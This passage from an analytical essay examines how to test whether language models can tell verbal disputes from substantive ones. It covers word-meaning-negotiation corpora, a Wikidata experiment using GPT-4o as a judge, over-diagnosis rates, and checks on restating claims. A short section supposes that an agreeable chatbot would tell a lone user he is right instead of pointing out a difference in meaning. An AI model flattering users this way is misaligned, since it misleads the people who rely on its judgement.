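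The designer would have to guard against careless answers. Suppose 90% of people really call a 17-year-old a child, 10% really say "adult", and 6% of all answers are slips. If the designer asks only once, more than a third of the pairs who seem to differ will actually use the word the same way. If the designer asks everyone twice and keeps only the people who give the same answer both times, that share falls to about 4%. This assumes that the second slip is independent of the first. Changing the wording and leaving some time between the two questions would help with that, and would also make it harder for people to repeat an answer from memory.

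People may also use a word differently in a survey and in an argument. Someone might say "child" in a questionnaire and "adult" when discussing a burglary, which would fit Johns's finding that one person's meanings vary by topic. The survey should therefore ask about the kinds of cases that people will later discuss. The designer should also repeat the question about the burglar after the conversation, because Emil might have changed his standard while talking to Rosa.

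Professional vocabulary would be a good place to look for pairs. *Same Words, Same Context, Different Meanings* gives the example of "hazard". Toxicologists use it for anything that could cause harm, including water, which can be fatal in extreme amounts. Most other people use it only for things likely to cause harm. When toxicologists classified coffee as a hazard, a California judge ruled that the state had to warn consumers about it, probably taking "hazard" to mean that coffee was dangerous. A short survey of toxicologists and judges would show this difference if it told both groups how much water or coffee it takes to hurt someone.

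### When speakers stop to discuss a word

Speakers sometimes discover a difference of meaning during a conversation. In a word meaning negotiation, they interrupt the conversation to discuss what a word means. According to the research group NeWMe ("negotiating word meaning"), this often begins when someone asks "What do you mean by X?" or objects that something isn't X. The speakers may then offer definitions, give examples or quote a dictionary.

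Linguists divide a typical negotiation over a word's meaning into three parts. The *trigger* is the use of a word that causes trouble, the *indicator* is the remark that draws attention to it, and the *negotiation* is the discussion that follows. In one recorded phone call, a speaker who rarely votes for a winner gives the reason as being "very liberal politically". The other person asks what "liberal" means, and the speaker answers, "like pretty left wing Democrat". This misunderstanding is more exactly a lack of understanding, since the person who asked admits to knowing nothing about politics.

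Other negotiations start with a disagreement about how to use a word. In an online discussion, one person claims that true waffles are crisp on the outside, fluffy on the inside and at least twice as high as a pancake. The other quotes a dictionary that doesn't mention fluffiness or height. The first admits adding the height for dramatic effect, but insists that the waffles at the restaurant chain Waffle House aren't crisp and so don't fit the definition. The second replies that Waffle House may simply undercook them.

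The phone call contains a question about a word but no dispute. The waffle discussion is a dispute, and probably a verbal one. Without the word "waffle", both speakers could agree that the restaurant serves soft cakes made in a waffle iron, or in "a hot mould with a grid pattern" if "waffle iron" is also barred. This may also be a metalinguistic negotiation, since each speaker wants the other to accept a standard. If a corpus labels the first case "misunderstanding" and the second "disagreement", someone would still have to check whether the speakers agree about everything except the word to identify which disputes are verbal.

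### The NeWMe corpus

*Le corpus NeWMe* (Garí Soler, Myrendal and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest freely available hand-annotated collection of word meaning negotiations. It draws on three existing collections of English conversation. The first consists of phone calls between two people. The second, the British National Corpus, includes conversations, interviews and lectures. The third comes from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions.

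Negotiations are rare, so the researchers first searched for about 30 kinds of expression, such as "What do you mean by" and "This is not". They also looked for remarks that repeat the previous speaker's words with a question mark, such as "Hard facts?". Two experts then read the results. They found 404 complete negotiations, 203 attempts that nobody took up, and 54 related cases, such as speakers who asked about a word they had used themselves. All 661 contain an indicator:

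| Source | Remarks found by the search | Real indicators | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone calls | 1,299 | 43 | 3% |
| British National Corpus | 3,824 | 192 | 5% |
| Reddit | 2,656 | 426 | 16% |

More than 90% of the search results were false alarms. For example, "what do you mean" can introduce a question about a whole argument, and "this is not" can introduce almost anything.

Misunderstandings are more common in speech, and disagreements dominate online. In the part of the corpus that the researchers later used to test models, 23 of the 24 disagreements came from Reddit. Misunderstandings also seem to involve concrete words, and disagreements abstract ones, as the title of Noble, Larsson and Myrendal (2025), *Misunderstanding the Concrete, Disagreeing About the Abstract*, indicates. The Reddit material is the most promising for a test of verbal disputes because people there contradict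 each other. But it comes from a forum devoted to argument, where people may pay more attention to definitions than they do at work or at home.

The two experts agreed on an estimated 86 to 96% of the portion they both annotated. Much of this agreement could be due to chance, because most of the search results are obviously irrelevant. Only 8.5% of the results are real indicators, and two people who each marked a random 8.5% as real would agree on 84% of the results. If the 86% is a simple percentage for the usual mix of results, it is only slightly better than chance. Agreement of 96% would be much more convincing.

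### Detecting the indicators

*Toward the Automatic Detection of Word Meaning Negotiation Indicators in Conversation* (Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel, 2025) tested whether models can detect indicators, which are remarks that signal a need to discuss a word's meaning. Each model classified remarks as indicators or not, in some versions with the surrounding conversation included. The researchers trained several small classifiers on part of the corpus and prompted three language models without training them, trying up to 19 prompts. The baseline was a simple program that looked for the search expressions most often found in real indicators.

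| Method | Best F1 |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, a classifier trained for the task | 49% |
| OLMo-2-7B, prompted | 12% |
| Search expressions alone | 12% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | 10% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, prompted | 6% |

Only 98 of the 4,410 remarks in the test were indicators, so a program that always answered "yes" would have an F1 of about 4%. OLMo found about a third of the indicators but flagged more than 400 other remarks, so its precision was only 7%. RoBERTa found 55% of the indicators with a precision of 44%.

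The rarity of indicators in the test set explains much of why the scores are low. In the training data, about one remark in six was an indicator. If the test set had had the same proportion and each model had kept the same recall and false positive rate, OLMo's F1 would have been around 37% and RoBERTa's around 68%. OLMo would still have ranked below RoBERTa, but its score would have looked much better.

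The prompted models were also weak. Two had only 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the researchers compressed the 70-billion-parameter one to 4 bits per parameter. Today's best models are far stronger and would very probably do better at recognising that "what do you mean by liberal" is a question about a word, so the 12% is a poor guide to what language models can do now.

RoBERTa did best when given a single sentence. Adding more of the conversation usually made the classifiers worse, although some remarks cannot be classified without it. For example, "What does this mean?" is probably about a word if the previous speaker said "I have osteoarthritis", but not if the previous speaker said that a statue has its eyes covered. A stronger model should be able to use this context, and would need to in a test of verbal disputes, because the evidence for what each side means is spread over several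 turns.

RoBERTa also did better on Reddit, where it scored 54%, than on the British National Corpus, where it scored 38%. It caught 79% of the indicators of disagreement but only 41% of the indicators of misunderstanding. This may be because nearly all the disagreements were on Reddit, where the sentences are more complete and there was more training data. RoBERTa correctly classified 99% of the remarks that had nothing to do with clarification, but only 58% of those that asked for clarification of something other than a word. The Errors on this second group are the most relevant here, because they are the cases in which a model would mistake an ordinary question for a question about meaning. The test included only 24 such remarks, too few for a precise estimate.

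To see what the search had missed, the researchers ran their best models on conversations in which it had found nothing. One researcher then checked 600 of the models' answers. Only eight of these remarks were real indicators. The models had correctly flagged four of them and wrongly flagged 160 other remarks. Still, some of the discoveries were useful, such as "To you, hope means inaction", a remark about the meaning of a word that none of the original search expressions would have found.

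### Differences that nobody mentions

Even a model with a perfect score in this experiment might be unable to diagnose a verbal dispute. An indicator is a remark by someone who has already noticed a problem with a word. To recognise one, a model has to understand the remark, but it doesn't have to notice the problem on its own or judge whether a dispute depends on it. Nobody in James's camping party asked "What do you mean by 'round'?" until James arrived, so the argument before then would have contained no indicator for a model to detect.

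The corpus can't show how common such cases are, because it contains only differences that speakers noticed and mentioned, almost all of them near one of the set expressions. Since people overestimate how many others share their concepts, they probably miss many differences, including the sort that Liu and colleagues planted in their meetings. The rest of the conversations are therefore not reliable examples of shared meaning. If a model reported a difference that the speakers hadn't noticed, it could be right, but an answer key based on the corpus would count its answer as a false positive.

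The corpus could be more useful if a designer cut the conversations short. A model would see the phone call up to "very liberal politically" and have to say which word might cause trouble and what the speaker meant by it. This would test whether the model can notice a problem before the listener mentions it, and the speaker's explanation in the next few turns would serve as the answer key. For disputes such as the one about waffles, the designer could also cut the conversation before the speakers explain what they mean, ask for a diagnosis, and compare it with their explanations. Speakers may change their definitions as they argue, so the earliest explanation is usually the safest to use.

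*Words that Work* (Noble, 2026), slides for a March 2026 seminar, describes a newer method that doesn't depend on set expressions. It measures how much the meaning of an expression depends on the conversation around it. A small language model writes five definitions of the expression from the current turn alone, and another five from the whole conversation up to that point. A second model turns each definition into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The score is one minus the cosine similarity between the averages of the two groups, so it is zero when the averages point in the same direction and grows as their directions diverge.

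Noble applied this to about 60,000 noun phrases from 262 group discussions in the United States. In one discussion, a man complains that his city imports "talent" instead of growing it. Given only that turn, the model defined talent as a highly skilled and accomplished individual. When it was given the whole conversation, its definition mentioned people whose skills are valuable to the community, in fields such as education and social work.

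The scores were related to how much of the conversation the model had seen, but nobody has checked them against human judgements. The definitions came from a model with only one billion parameters, and five new definitions would differ somewhat from the first five even without extra context. The method measures how a conversation changes the meaning of a word, not whether two speakers mean different things by it. Researchers could adapt it to verbal disputes by having a model define "talent" from each speaker's remarks separately and comparing the results. This would still confuse meanings with beliefs unless the researchers questioned the speakers about their beliefs before the conversation began.

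## Do models call too many disagreements merely semantic?

No published study seems to measure how often language models mistake substantive disagreements for verbal ones. The nearest is a July 2024 experiment in Allen and Groth (2025), *A Benchmark for the Detection of Metalinguistic Disagreements*, which tested whether models that contradict a database sometimes do so because they interpret its terms differently. The cause matters to the people who maintain databases because correcting a factual error requires supplying the right fact, while resolving a difference in interpretation requires a clearer definition.

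### Nine models and 250 facts

The database was Wikidata, a free collection of facts that volunteers edit. It stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "chocolate, made from material, sugar". Allen and Groth took 250 of these facts, gave nine models the matching Wikipedia abstracts, and asked them to say whether each fact was true and explain their answers. GPT-4o then judged whether the explanations showed a disagreement about the meaning of a term.

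Allen and Groth report the results as shares of all 250 facts, which range from 4 to 26%. The share of each model's rejections is more useful here, because a model that accepts a fact has no disagreement to diagnose:

| Model | Facts it rejected | Rejections that GPT-4o put down to meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 42 | 11 | 26% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 51 | 14 | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52 | 16 | 31% |
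| Mixtral 8x7B | 78 | 29 | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 26 | 10 | 38% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75 | 29 | 39% |
| Llama 3 70B | 71 | 28 | 39% |
| GPT-4 | 33 | 16 | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 126 | 66 | 52% |

Overall, GPT-4o attributed 219 of the 554 rejections (40%) to meaning. Mistral 7B stands out, but the differences among the other eight models are no larger than chance would produce.

The table doesn't show whether 40% is too high, because no human checked the labels, as Allen and Groth acknowledge. If all 219 labels were correct, GPT-4o's false positive rate was zero. If half were wrong and GPT-4o missed no real differences of meaning, the rate was about 25%.

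The label also means something slightly different from "merely verbal". Allen and Groth call a disagreement metalinguistic if it is about the meaning or use of words, such as whether to call a tomato a fruit or a vegetable. People in a metalinguistic negotiation, the subject of Plunkett and Sundell's *Varieties of metalinguistic negotiation*, still have something to settle. So GPT-4o could have been right that a rejection was about meaning even if the disagreement was not merely verbal.

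Researchers still use models to assign labels like these. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol sorted conflicts between sources into four kinds, including differences of scope or definition and direct disagreements about what happened. The study then tested 32 models, which on average achieved complete recall on 30.5% of the questions about scope or definition and 18.0% of those about direct disagreements. If GPT-5.6-Sol mislabeled some direct disagreements as differences of scope or definition, the true gap is probably larger.

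### Chocolate and James II

Allen and Groth quote two of the Claude 3 Haiku explanations that GPT-4o classified as disagreements about meaning. In the first, Haiku rejected the claim that chocolate is made from sugar. It wrote that chocolate comes from cacao seeds and that people add sugar to make sweet chocolate, but that sugar isn't a primary ingredient. Allen and Groth take this to be a disagreement about the meaning of "made from material", which Haiku seems to reserve for main ingredients.

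The method of elimination mostly supports them. Without the words "made from", Haiku and a Wikidata editor could agree that cacao goes into all chocolate and sugar into the sweet kind. But the disputed word might be "chocolate", if the editor used it for a chocolate bar and Haiku used it for the ground cacao. Haiku also wrote that the passage never mentions sugar as a material that chocolate is made from. If that was its real reason, it treated a claim as false because the passage didn't state it, which is a mistake in reasoning rather than a difference in meaning.

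The second example is harder to defend. Wikidata lists James II of England as "followed by" Mary II. Haiku accepted that Mary replaced James after his removal in 1688, but concluded that she therefore "did not immediately follow" him. Allen and Groth interpret this as Haiku treating "replaced by", a separate Wikidata relation, as a better fit for the history than "followed by".

Perhaps it does, but the explanation fits at least two other readings. Haiku may have believed that someone else reigned between James and Mary, which would make the disagreement factual. Or it may have been confused, since someone who replaces a king normally follows him. Two questions would help separate these readings. The first is who reigned between James and Mary. If Haiku named someone, the disagreement would be factual. The second is whether Richard II was followed by Henry IV, who took the throne after Richard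 was removed in 1399. If Haiku said yes, it doesn't reserve "followed by" for peaceful successions, and its answer about James was probably a mistake.

GPT-4o was given only the explanation, which wasn't enough to determine which reading was right. Allen and Groth list this among the weaknesses of the experiment, because an apparent disagreement about meaning may be a hallucination or a misreading of the passage.

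Sometimes the model may be right and the database wrong. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy* (2025) found that the 2024 version of Wikidata still confused individual things with classes of things. The study covered how Wikidata sorts things into classes, not relations like "followed by", but its finding is a reason not to treat every rejection as the model's error.

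### The benchmark that Allen and Groth proposed

Allen and Groth suggest a better test, in which human experts would label clear cases of agreement, factual disagreement and disagreement about meaning. It would draw on several databases and include ambiguous terms, facts that change over time, and words like "tall" that apply by degree. It would also include negative examples, where no disagreement about meaning should occur, so a model that reported one would be over-diagnosing.

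As a first step, they planned to show people a summary of a Wikipedia page and a statement from Wikidata. People who disagreed with the statement would say whether they disputed the facts or the meaning of a term. This would be cheap, but people in a verbal dispute often don't realise that they are in one. The labels would also describe people's reasons for rejecting a statement, which may differ from a model's. A person might reject the claim about chocolate because of the word "material", while a model might reject it because the passage didn't mention sugar. To measure over-diagnosis, annotators would need to label the models' own explanations.

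The benchmark doesn't seem to have progressed beyond the "initial proof of concept" that Allen and Groth put online. Bradley Allen's publication list on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, runs into 2026 and includes no paper that reports a finished version. The abstract of his doctoral thesis, *Neurosymbolic knowledge engineering with natural language* (2026), states that models' explanations can be used to distinguish factual errors from disagreements about meaning, but it doesn't mention human labels.

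A useful version could be small, since the 554 explanations already exist and two or three careful people could label them in a few days. Negative examples are also easy to write. For example, an explanation could reject "James II was followed by Mary II" by wrongly claiming that George I came next, which is a plain factual error. If a judge made no mistakes on 120 varied examples like this, one could be about 95% confident that its false positive rate on such cases was below 2.5%.

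The harder cases would need more care. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models agreed with human annotators much less often on texts the annotators disagreed about, and that the models also disagreed more with each other on those texts. The judge is clearly at fault if it gives a wrong answer about an obvious factual error, but it might not be if its answer about chocolate is disputed.

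Existing data could also provide a rough estimate. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) asks models to label the kind of conflict in a set of search results. One label, "complementary information", covers underspecified questions whose answers don't contradict each other, for instance because the answer depends on the city and the time of day. Another covers opposing opinions or research findings. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) uses the same categories. Anyone with the models' answers could count how often the models give the first label to results that deserve the second. This mistake is very close to over-diagnosis but not identical, because an underspecified question need not contain a word that people use in two senses.

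### Training towards balance

Training models to be balanced and agreeable may be one cause of over-diagnosis. "You just mean different things by the word" is pleasant to hear because it lets both sides be right, so a model that has learned to avoid taking sides might say it too often.

Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, provide some evidence about balance. They collected about 900 questions on which people disagree, such as whether a large social circle is better than a few close friends, and gave them to five models in three roles:

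- As answer generators, the models could agree, disagree or call the question debatable.
- As judges, they compared two short arguments for opposite answers and could declare a tie, or they scored each argument separately.
- As debaters, two copies of a model argued for three rounds, and a third copy picked a winner or declared a tie.

The models were often neutral when they answered the questions themselves, but much less so when they compared two arguments. For subjective questions, controversial questions and unsolved scientific questions, the share of neutral verdicts fell by 72 to 96 percentage points, depending on the model and question type. In debates, the verdict depended much more on which model judged than on which models argued. As a judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku declared a tie about 10% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B did so more than 60% of the time.

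At least in these older models, a habit of balance exists, but it depends heavily on the model's role and also on the wording of the prompt. In an early trial without an explicit neutral option, GPT-4o often picked a side. If balance causes models to call too many disagreements merely semantic, they should do so more when two people ask a chatbot to settle their argument than when a researcher uses the same model as a judge. Nobody seems to have tested this.

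The study is weaker evidence about verbal disputes than it may seem. One of its questions is "Are there parallel universes?", and a model can call that debatable without suggesting that people only disagree about the word "universe". The judges also had instructions to assess qualities such as accuracy and depth, so they may have picked a winner only because one argument was better written. Radharapu and colleagues mention whether a hot dog is a sandwich as an obvious case of linguistic ambiguity, but their own linguistic questions were about which of two events better explained how a short story ended.

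Agreeableness could also have the opposite effect and lead a model to miss a verbal dispute. If Ben alone asks a chatbot whether the café is cheap, an agreeable chatbot would tell him he is right instead of pointing out that he and Ana define "cheap" differently. A test designer could present the same dispute three times, once from each side and once from a bystander, and see whether the model's diagnosis changes.

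### Charitable interpretation

A model may also call too many disputes verbal because it interprets speakers too generously, as if applying Hirsch's principle of charity without limits. GPT-4o's verdict on James II looks like an example. Haiku's explanation makes little sense if "followed by" has its usual meaning, so GPT-4o may have read the phrase in an unusual sense.

Mistral 7B's results fit this explanation. It was one of the weakest models and rejected half of the facts, so many of its explanations were probably confused. GPT-4o attributed a larger share of them to differences in meaning than it did for any other model. But GPT-4 had the second-largest share, 48%, although it rejected only 33 facts. Weak models may also use some relations in odd ways, in which case GPT-4o classified those explanations correctly.

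Models don't interpret everything charitably. Most of the models Su and Cardie tested simply answered ambiguous questions. Models may be too charitable mainly when a prompt raises the possibility of a second meaning.

One can nearly always find a second meaning, as in Abreu Zavaleta's puzzle. A charitable judge can therefore identify a real difference in meaning and still be wrong to conclude that the dispute depends on it.

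### Cues in the wording

A model might also react to phrases such as "it depends what you mean" without checking whether the meaning matters. Haiku's explanation about James II, for example, includes a sentence on what "followed by" implies, and GPT-4o may have based its verdict on that sentence.

Such phrases are poor evidence in this experiment because it is hard to explain why a statement is false without saying what it means. Suppose a model wrote, "The capital is the seat of government, and Australia's government sits in Sydney, so Canberra is not the capital." The model has defined "capital" correctly but is wrong about where Australia's government sits.

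Either this explanation or excessive charity could explain the two printed examples. Telling them apart requires control items, such as substantive disputes full of talk about definitions. One could also delete the sentence about what "followed by" implies, leave Haiku's other claims unchanged, and run the judge again. If the label changed, the deleted sentence was responsible.

### Being asked to look

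The best-supported cause may be that a model told to look for something tends to report it too often. In *Corpus of Cross-lingual Dialogues with Minutes and Detection of Misunderstandings* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro looked for misunderstandings in two-person conversations. It found an estimated 77% of them, but only about 47% of its reports were correct.

That model is old, but *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (November 2026) shows the same pattern. Models looked for features of the dialect in transcripts and found nearly all the real cases. But when two models did not reason first, only 22% and 23% of their reports of verbs without the third-person "-s", as in "she walk", were correct. The models mostly misjudged things people had really said, since only about 4% of the passages quoted in false reports failed to match the transcript.

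Neither task involves deciding whether a dispute is verbal, so these percentages can't be used to estimate how often models get that wrong. The tendency also isn't universal, since GPT-4 rarely called Su and Cardie's clear questions ambiguous. Still, Allen and Groth's judge had the same kind of task as a model checking for verbal disputes, because it had to decide whether each explanation showed one particular thing.

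The problem could grow if developers build tools specifically to find ambiguity. Staliūnaitė and Vlachos (2025) argue in *DIS2DIS* that when people genuinely disagree about whether a claim is true, explaining the ambiguity is better than predicting a verdict. That is sensible for an ambiguous claim, but a tool that always looks for ambiguity will need to be tested on many disagreements that don't come from ambiguity.

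### Eighteen correct diagnoses out of 42

When verbal disputes are rare, even a fairly low rate of over-diagnosis can mean that most of the disputes a model calls verbal are substantive. Suppose that 20 of 100 disputes are verbal, and that a model catches 90% of those but wrongly calls 30% of the others verbal. It then labels 18 verbal disputes correctly and 24 substantive ones incorrectly, so only 43% of the 42 disputes it calls verbal really are.

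The model is much more reliable when it calls a dispute substantive. It does so for 58 disputes and is right about 56 of them, or 97%. But it labels only 74 of the 100 disputes correctly, and a model that called every dispute substantive would get 80 right.

If *b* is the share of disputes that are verbal, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then the share of "verbal" verdicts that are correct is

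*rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The table shows this share for a model that catches 90% of verbal disputes:

| Share of disputes that are verbal | False positive rate 30% | 10% | 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 32% | 65% |
| 20% | 43% | 69% | 90% |
| 50% | 75% | 90% | 97% |

If 20 of 100 disputes are verbal and a model wrongly calls 30% of the others verbal, catching every verbal dispute would raise the share of its "verbal" verdicts that are correct only from 43% to 45%. Reducing the false positive rate to 10% instead would raise that share to 69%.

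Nobody knows what share of real disputes are verbal. In the real meetings that Liu and colleagues studied, 18.1% of the 116 hidden disagreements that participants confirmed were about what a term meant, so 20% is not an absurd guess. But those participants thought they agreed, and the share could be quite different among people who are already arguing.

### The cost of each mistake

Whether 18 out of 42 is good enough depends on how much harm each of the two mistakes does. Suppose two nurses argue about whether a patient is stable. They use the word slightly differently, but they disagree because one thinks the patient's blood pressure has fallen in the last hour and the other thinks it has held steady. The patient is stable in both senses if the pressure has held steady, and in neither if it has fallen. If a model tells the nurses that they only mean different things by "stable", they may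 stop arguing without checking the blood pressure.

Failing to notice a verbal dispute usually does less harm than dismissing a substantive one as verbal. *Contested Metalinguistic Negotiation* (Rudolph 2023) gives the example of people who disagree about whether Buffalo is in the American Midwest, though they agree on all the relevant facts. If no one points out that their dispute is about a word, they will probably waste an evening arguing. But some missed verbal disputes do more harm. For example, two companies might delay a contract for months because their lawyers use "delivery" in different senses.

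Let *D* be the cost of dismissing a substantive dispute and *P* the cost of prolonging a verbal one. If the probability that a dispute is verbal is *p*, telling the parties so is worthwhile only when

*p* > *D* / (*D* + *P*)

If dismissing a real dispute is three times as harmful as prolonging an empty one, the model should be at least 75% sure that a dispute is verbal before calling it so. The model in the example is right only 43% of the time when it calls a dispute verbal. Passing on those verdicts would be worthwhile only if prolonging an empty dispute were at least a third more harmful than dismissing a real one.

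False alarms do less harm when someone can overrule the model. *Elenchus* (Allen, 2026) describes a system in which a language model points out possible contradictions in an expert's position. The expert can reject any of them, so a false alarm wastes one turn in the conversation, and Allen considers missed contradictions the more serious problem. That makes sense for an expert who knows the subject and wants to be challenged, but less so for the nurses, who may be tired of arguing and glad of a reason to stop.

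A model could make its mistakes less harmful by asking a question before it calls a disagreement merely semantic. It could ask the nurses, "Do you both think the blood pressure has held steady?" Answering takes a few seconds if they agree, and if they don't, they learn what to check.

Dismissing a dispute as merely semantic can also harm only one of the parties. Podosky's *Agency, Power, and Injustice in Metalinguistic Disagreement* describes a wrong that occurs when prejudice gives one speaker illegitimate control over what words mean in a conversation. Suppose an employee says that weekend work wasn't voluntary, because people who refused lost their bonus, and the manager says that it was voluntary and that nobody lost a bonus. A model that called this a disagreement about the word "voluntary" would leave open whether anyone lost a bonus, which would favor the manager.

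## Checking that a restatement without the word keeps each side's meaning

A model can also call a substantive dispute verbal because it has restated one side badly. Suppose Jonas stole a bicycle. Lena says he did it of his own free will. Omar says he didn't, because he couldn't have done otherwise. They agree that Jonas wanted the bicycle, that nobody threatened him, and that he knew stealing was wrong. Both also accept, for the sake of argument, that the laws of nature and the state of his brain left him no alternative.

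Suppose also that both use "free will" to mean the control people need over an act to deserve blame for it. Lena thinks that acting on one's own wishes, free from threats, is enough control. Omar thinks people also need a real alternative. A good restatement is that Lena thinks Jonas had enough control over what he did to deserve blame for it, and Omar thinks he didn't. They still disagree, so their dispute is substantive.

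Two other people could have a verbal dispute over the same sentence. Chalmers describes a pair who agree about how much moral responsibility people have if they can't do otherwise, and disagree only about whether "free will" requires more responsibility than that.

### Four bad restatements

| Failure | Restatement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A synonym brings the word back | Lena thinks Jonas acted of his own accord, and Omar thinks he didn't | The dispute is no clearer than before |
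| Omar's claim becomes weaker | Omar thinks Jonas had no alternative | Lena agrees, so the dispute looks verbal |
| Lena's claim becomes stronger | Lena thinks people deserve blame for everything they do | Lena and Omar both reject this, so they seem to agree |
| Omar's claim appears in Lena's terms | Omar thinks Jonas didn't act on his own wishes | Both know that he did, so Omar seems to have a fact wrong |

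Substituting a weaker claim is probably the most tempting mistake, because it resembles what James did with the squirrel. In the restatement, Lena says that Jonas acted on his own wishes, and Omar says that he had no alternative. Both are right, but these are only the reasons for their claims, and the restatement has dropped the question of whether Jonas deserves blame.

A version of elimination that Chalmers calls the "subscript gambit" can lead to the same mistake. It replaces the disputed word with two numbered terms, one for each side's definition. "Freedom₁" could be the ability to do what one wants, and "freedom₂" the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. The parties then look for a disagreement they can state in the new terms, such as whether moral responsibility requires freedom₂. A model that stops after writing the two definitions hasn't checked whether any such disagreement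 remains.

### Four checks

The simplest check is to search the restatement for the disputed word and related words and phrases. If the disputed word is "free", a program can search for "free", "freely", "voluntary" and "of his own accord". It will miss "it was up to him" if nobody put that on the list, and it can't detect whether the claim has changed. Choosing the list takes judgement because, as Chalmers notes, people in a verbal dispute sometimes also dispute which words are synonyms.

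A second check is to ask each party whether they accept the restatement. Lena would reject the claim that people deserve blame for everything they do, and Omar would reject the claim that Jonas didn't act on his own wishes. But Omar would accept "Jonas had no alternative", because he believes it. A better question for Omar is whether he would still disagree with Lena if she accepted that sentence. He would, because she could accept it and still blame Jonas.

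Another check is to ask Omar whether the original claim is true in each of several test cases, and then whether the restatement is. Suppose someone threatens Jonas's daughter to make him steal the bicycle, and he could still refuse. Omar would say that Jonas lacks free will but has an alternative, so "Jonas had no alternative" is a bad restatement of "Jonas lacked free will." This check finds a difference only if the set includes a case where the two verdicts differ. If they differ in 10% of possible cases, 20 cases chosen at random will miss the difference 12% of the time.

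Even a complete set of cases can miss a change of meaning. If Omar thought that having an alternative was all anyone needed for free will, he would give "had no alternative" and "lacked free will" the same verdict in every case. The restatement would still leave out blame, which is part of what he means.

In the fourth check, a model judges whether each sentence entails the other, meaning that neither can be true without the other. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) uses this standard to compare questions, and its instructions also forbid adding irrelevant information or omitting key information. Checking both directions catches restatements that are weaker than the original, which don't entail it, and those that are stronger, which it doesn't entail. However, the judge has to interpret the word as the speaker does. If it interprets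 "free will" as acting on one's own wishes for every speaker, it will accept the restatement of Omar's claim in Lena's terms.

| Bad restatement | Search | Party's endorsement | Test cases | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | Catches it if listed | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Weaker claim | Misses it | Misses it, unless the party says what is left to argue about | Catches it with the right case | Catches it |
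| Stronger claim | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it with the right case | Catches it |
| Other side's terms | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it if the judge knows the speaker's meaning |

Only the search catches the synonym. The other three checks look for sameness of meaning, and a synonym has the same meaning.

### One restatement, four checks

Suppose a model restates Lena's claim as "Jonas deserves punishment for what he did." The search finds nothing. Lena also accepts the sentence, since she thinks it is true and has been arguing for it. The test cases show a problem:

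| Case | Does Lena say he acted of his own free will? | Does Lena say he deserves punishment? |
|---|---|---|
| Jonas steals a bicycle because he wants one | Yes | Yes |
| Jonas steals it because someone threatens his daughter | No | No |
| Jonas takes it to fetch a doctor for an injured stranger | Yes | No |
| Jonas gives his own bicycle to a neighbour | Yes | No |

Entailment fails in one direction for the same reason. On Lena's meaning, nobody deserves punishment for an act without free will, so the restatement entails the original. But a person can act freely and do nothing wrong, so the original doesn't entail the restatement, which is a stronger claim. "Jonas had enough control over what he did to deserve punishment if it was wrong" passes in all four cases. If Lena and Omar then turned out to use "control" differently, the model would have to bar that word too.

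The flawed version would still have shown that the dispute is substantive, because Lena and Omar agree that the theft was wrong but disagree about whether Jonas deserves punishment. That is enough for Chalmers's method, which doesn't require an exact paraphrase. The standard should be much stricter when a model concludes that a dispute is verbal, because the parties could still disagree about anything the restatements leave out.

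### Whether models keep the meaning when they rewrite

Most research on rewriting concerns paraphrase, which has a different goal. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) defines paraphrases as units of language with the same meaning but possibly different words. One of its examples replaces "postpone" with "delay", which is a good paraphrase but would fail as a restatement without the disputed word if two people disagreed about whether someone had postponed a meeting.

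Models sometimes change a claim even when told to leave it alone. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave three models 86 student essays about self-driving cars, along with an expert's feedback on each. One student had written that the perks didn't outweigh the cons and that "perhaps" America wasn't ready. Claude Haiku was supposed to correct only the grammar, but its edit reversed the comparison, saying that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits. It also strengthened the second claim by deleting "perhaps" and added a condition, that America wouldn't be ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently.

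The researchers also measured how much each essay's meaning changed by comparing numerical representations of the text. By this measure, the models' revisions changed the meaning more than the students' own did, even when the models were told to make minimal edits. This is weaker evidence than the example because the representations also reflect style.

Summaries tend to make claims stronger. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for three changes: from a limited group to a whole category, from the past tense to the present, and from a finding to a recommendation. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of one of these kinds, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. The number rose to 80 when the prompt told the model to avoid inaccuracies. The Claude models overgeneralised least,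 and some hardly did so at all.

These models are old, and a summary has to leave something out, unlike a restatement of one sentence. But a model could easily make the same change to Omar's claim by turning a statement about Jonas into one about everybody. The result for the accuracy prompt is also a reason not to rely on an instruction such as "keep the meaning exactly the same".

*Simplifications are Absolutists* (2025) found that models showed less awareness of a word's different senses when they defined it in simplified language. A natural prompt for a restatement, such as "Explain what Omar means in simple terms", could therefore remove the distinction between his meaning and the other side's.

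A bad rewrite can also affect later steps. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), models reworded claims before another model checked them against evidence. Rewrites that changed a claim's meaning tended to shift the checker's confidence more than those that didn't. None of these studies barred models from using a particular word, so they don't show how often models fail to restate a claim without the disputed term. That task is probably harder than ordinary rewriting, because the most natural words aren't available.

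### Whether models can judge sameness of meaning

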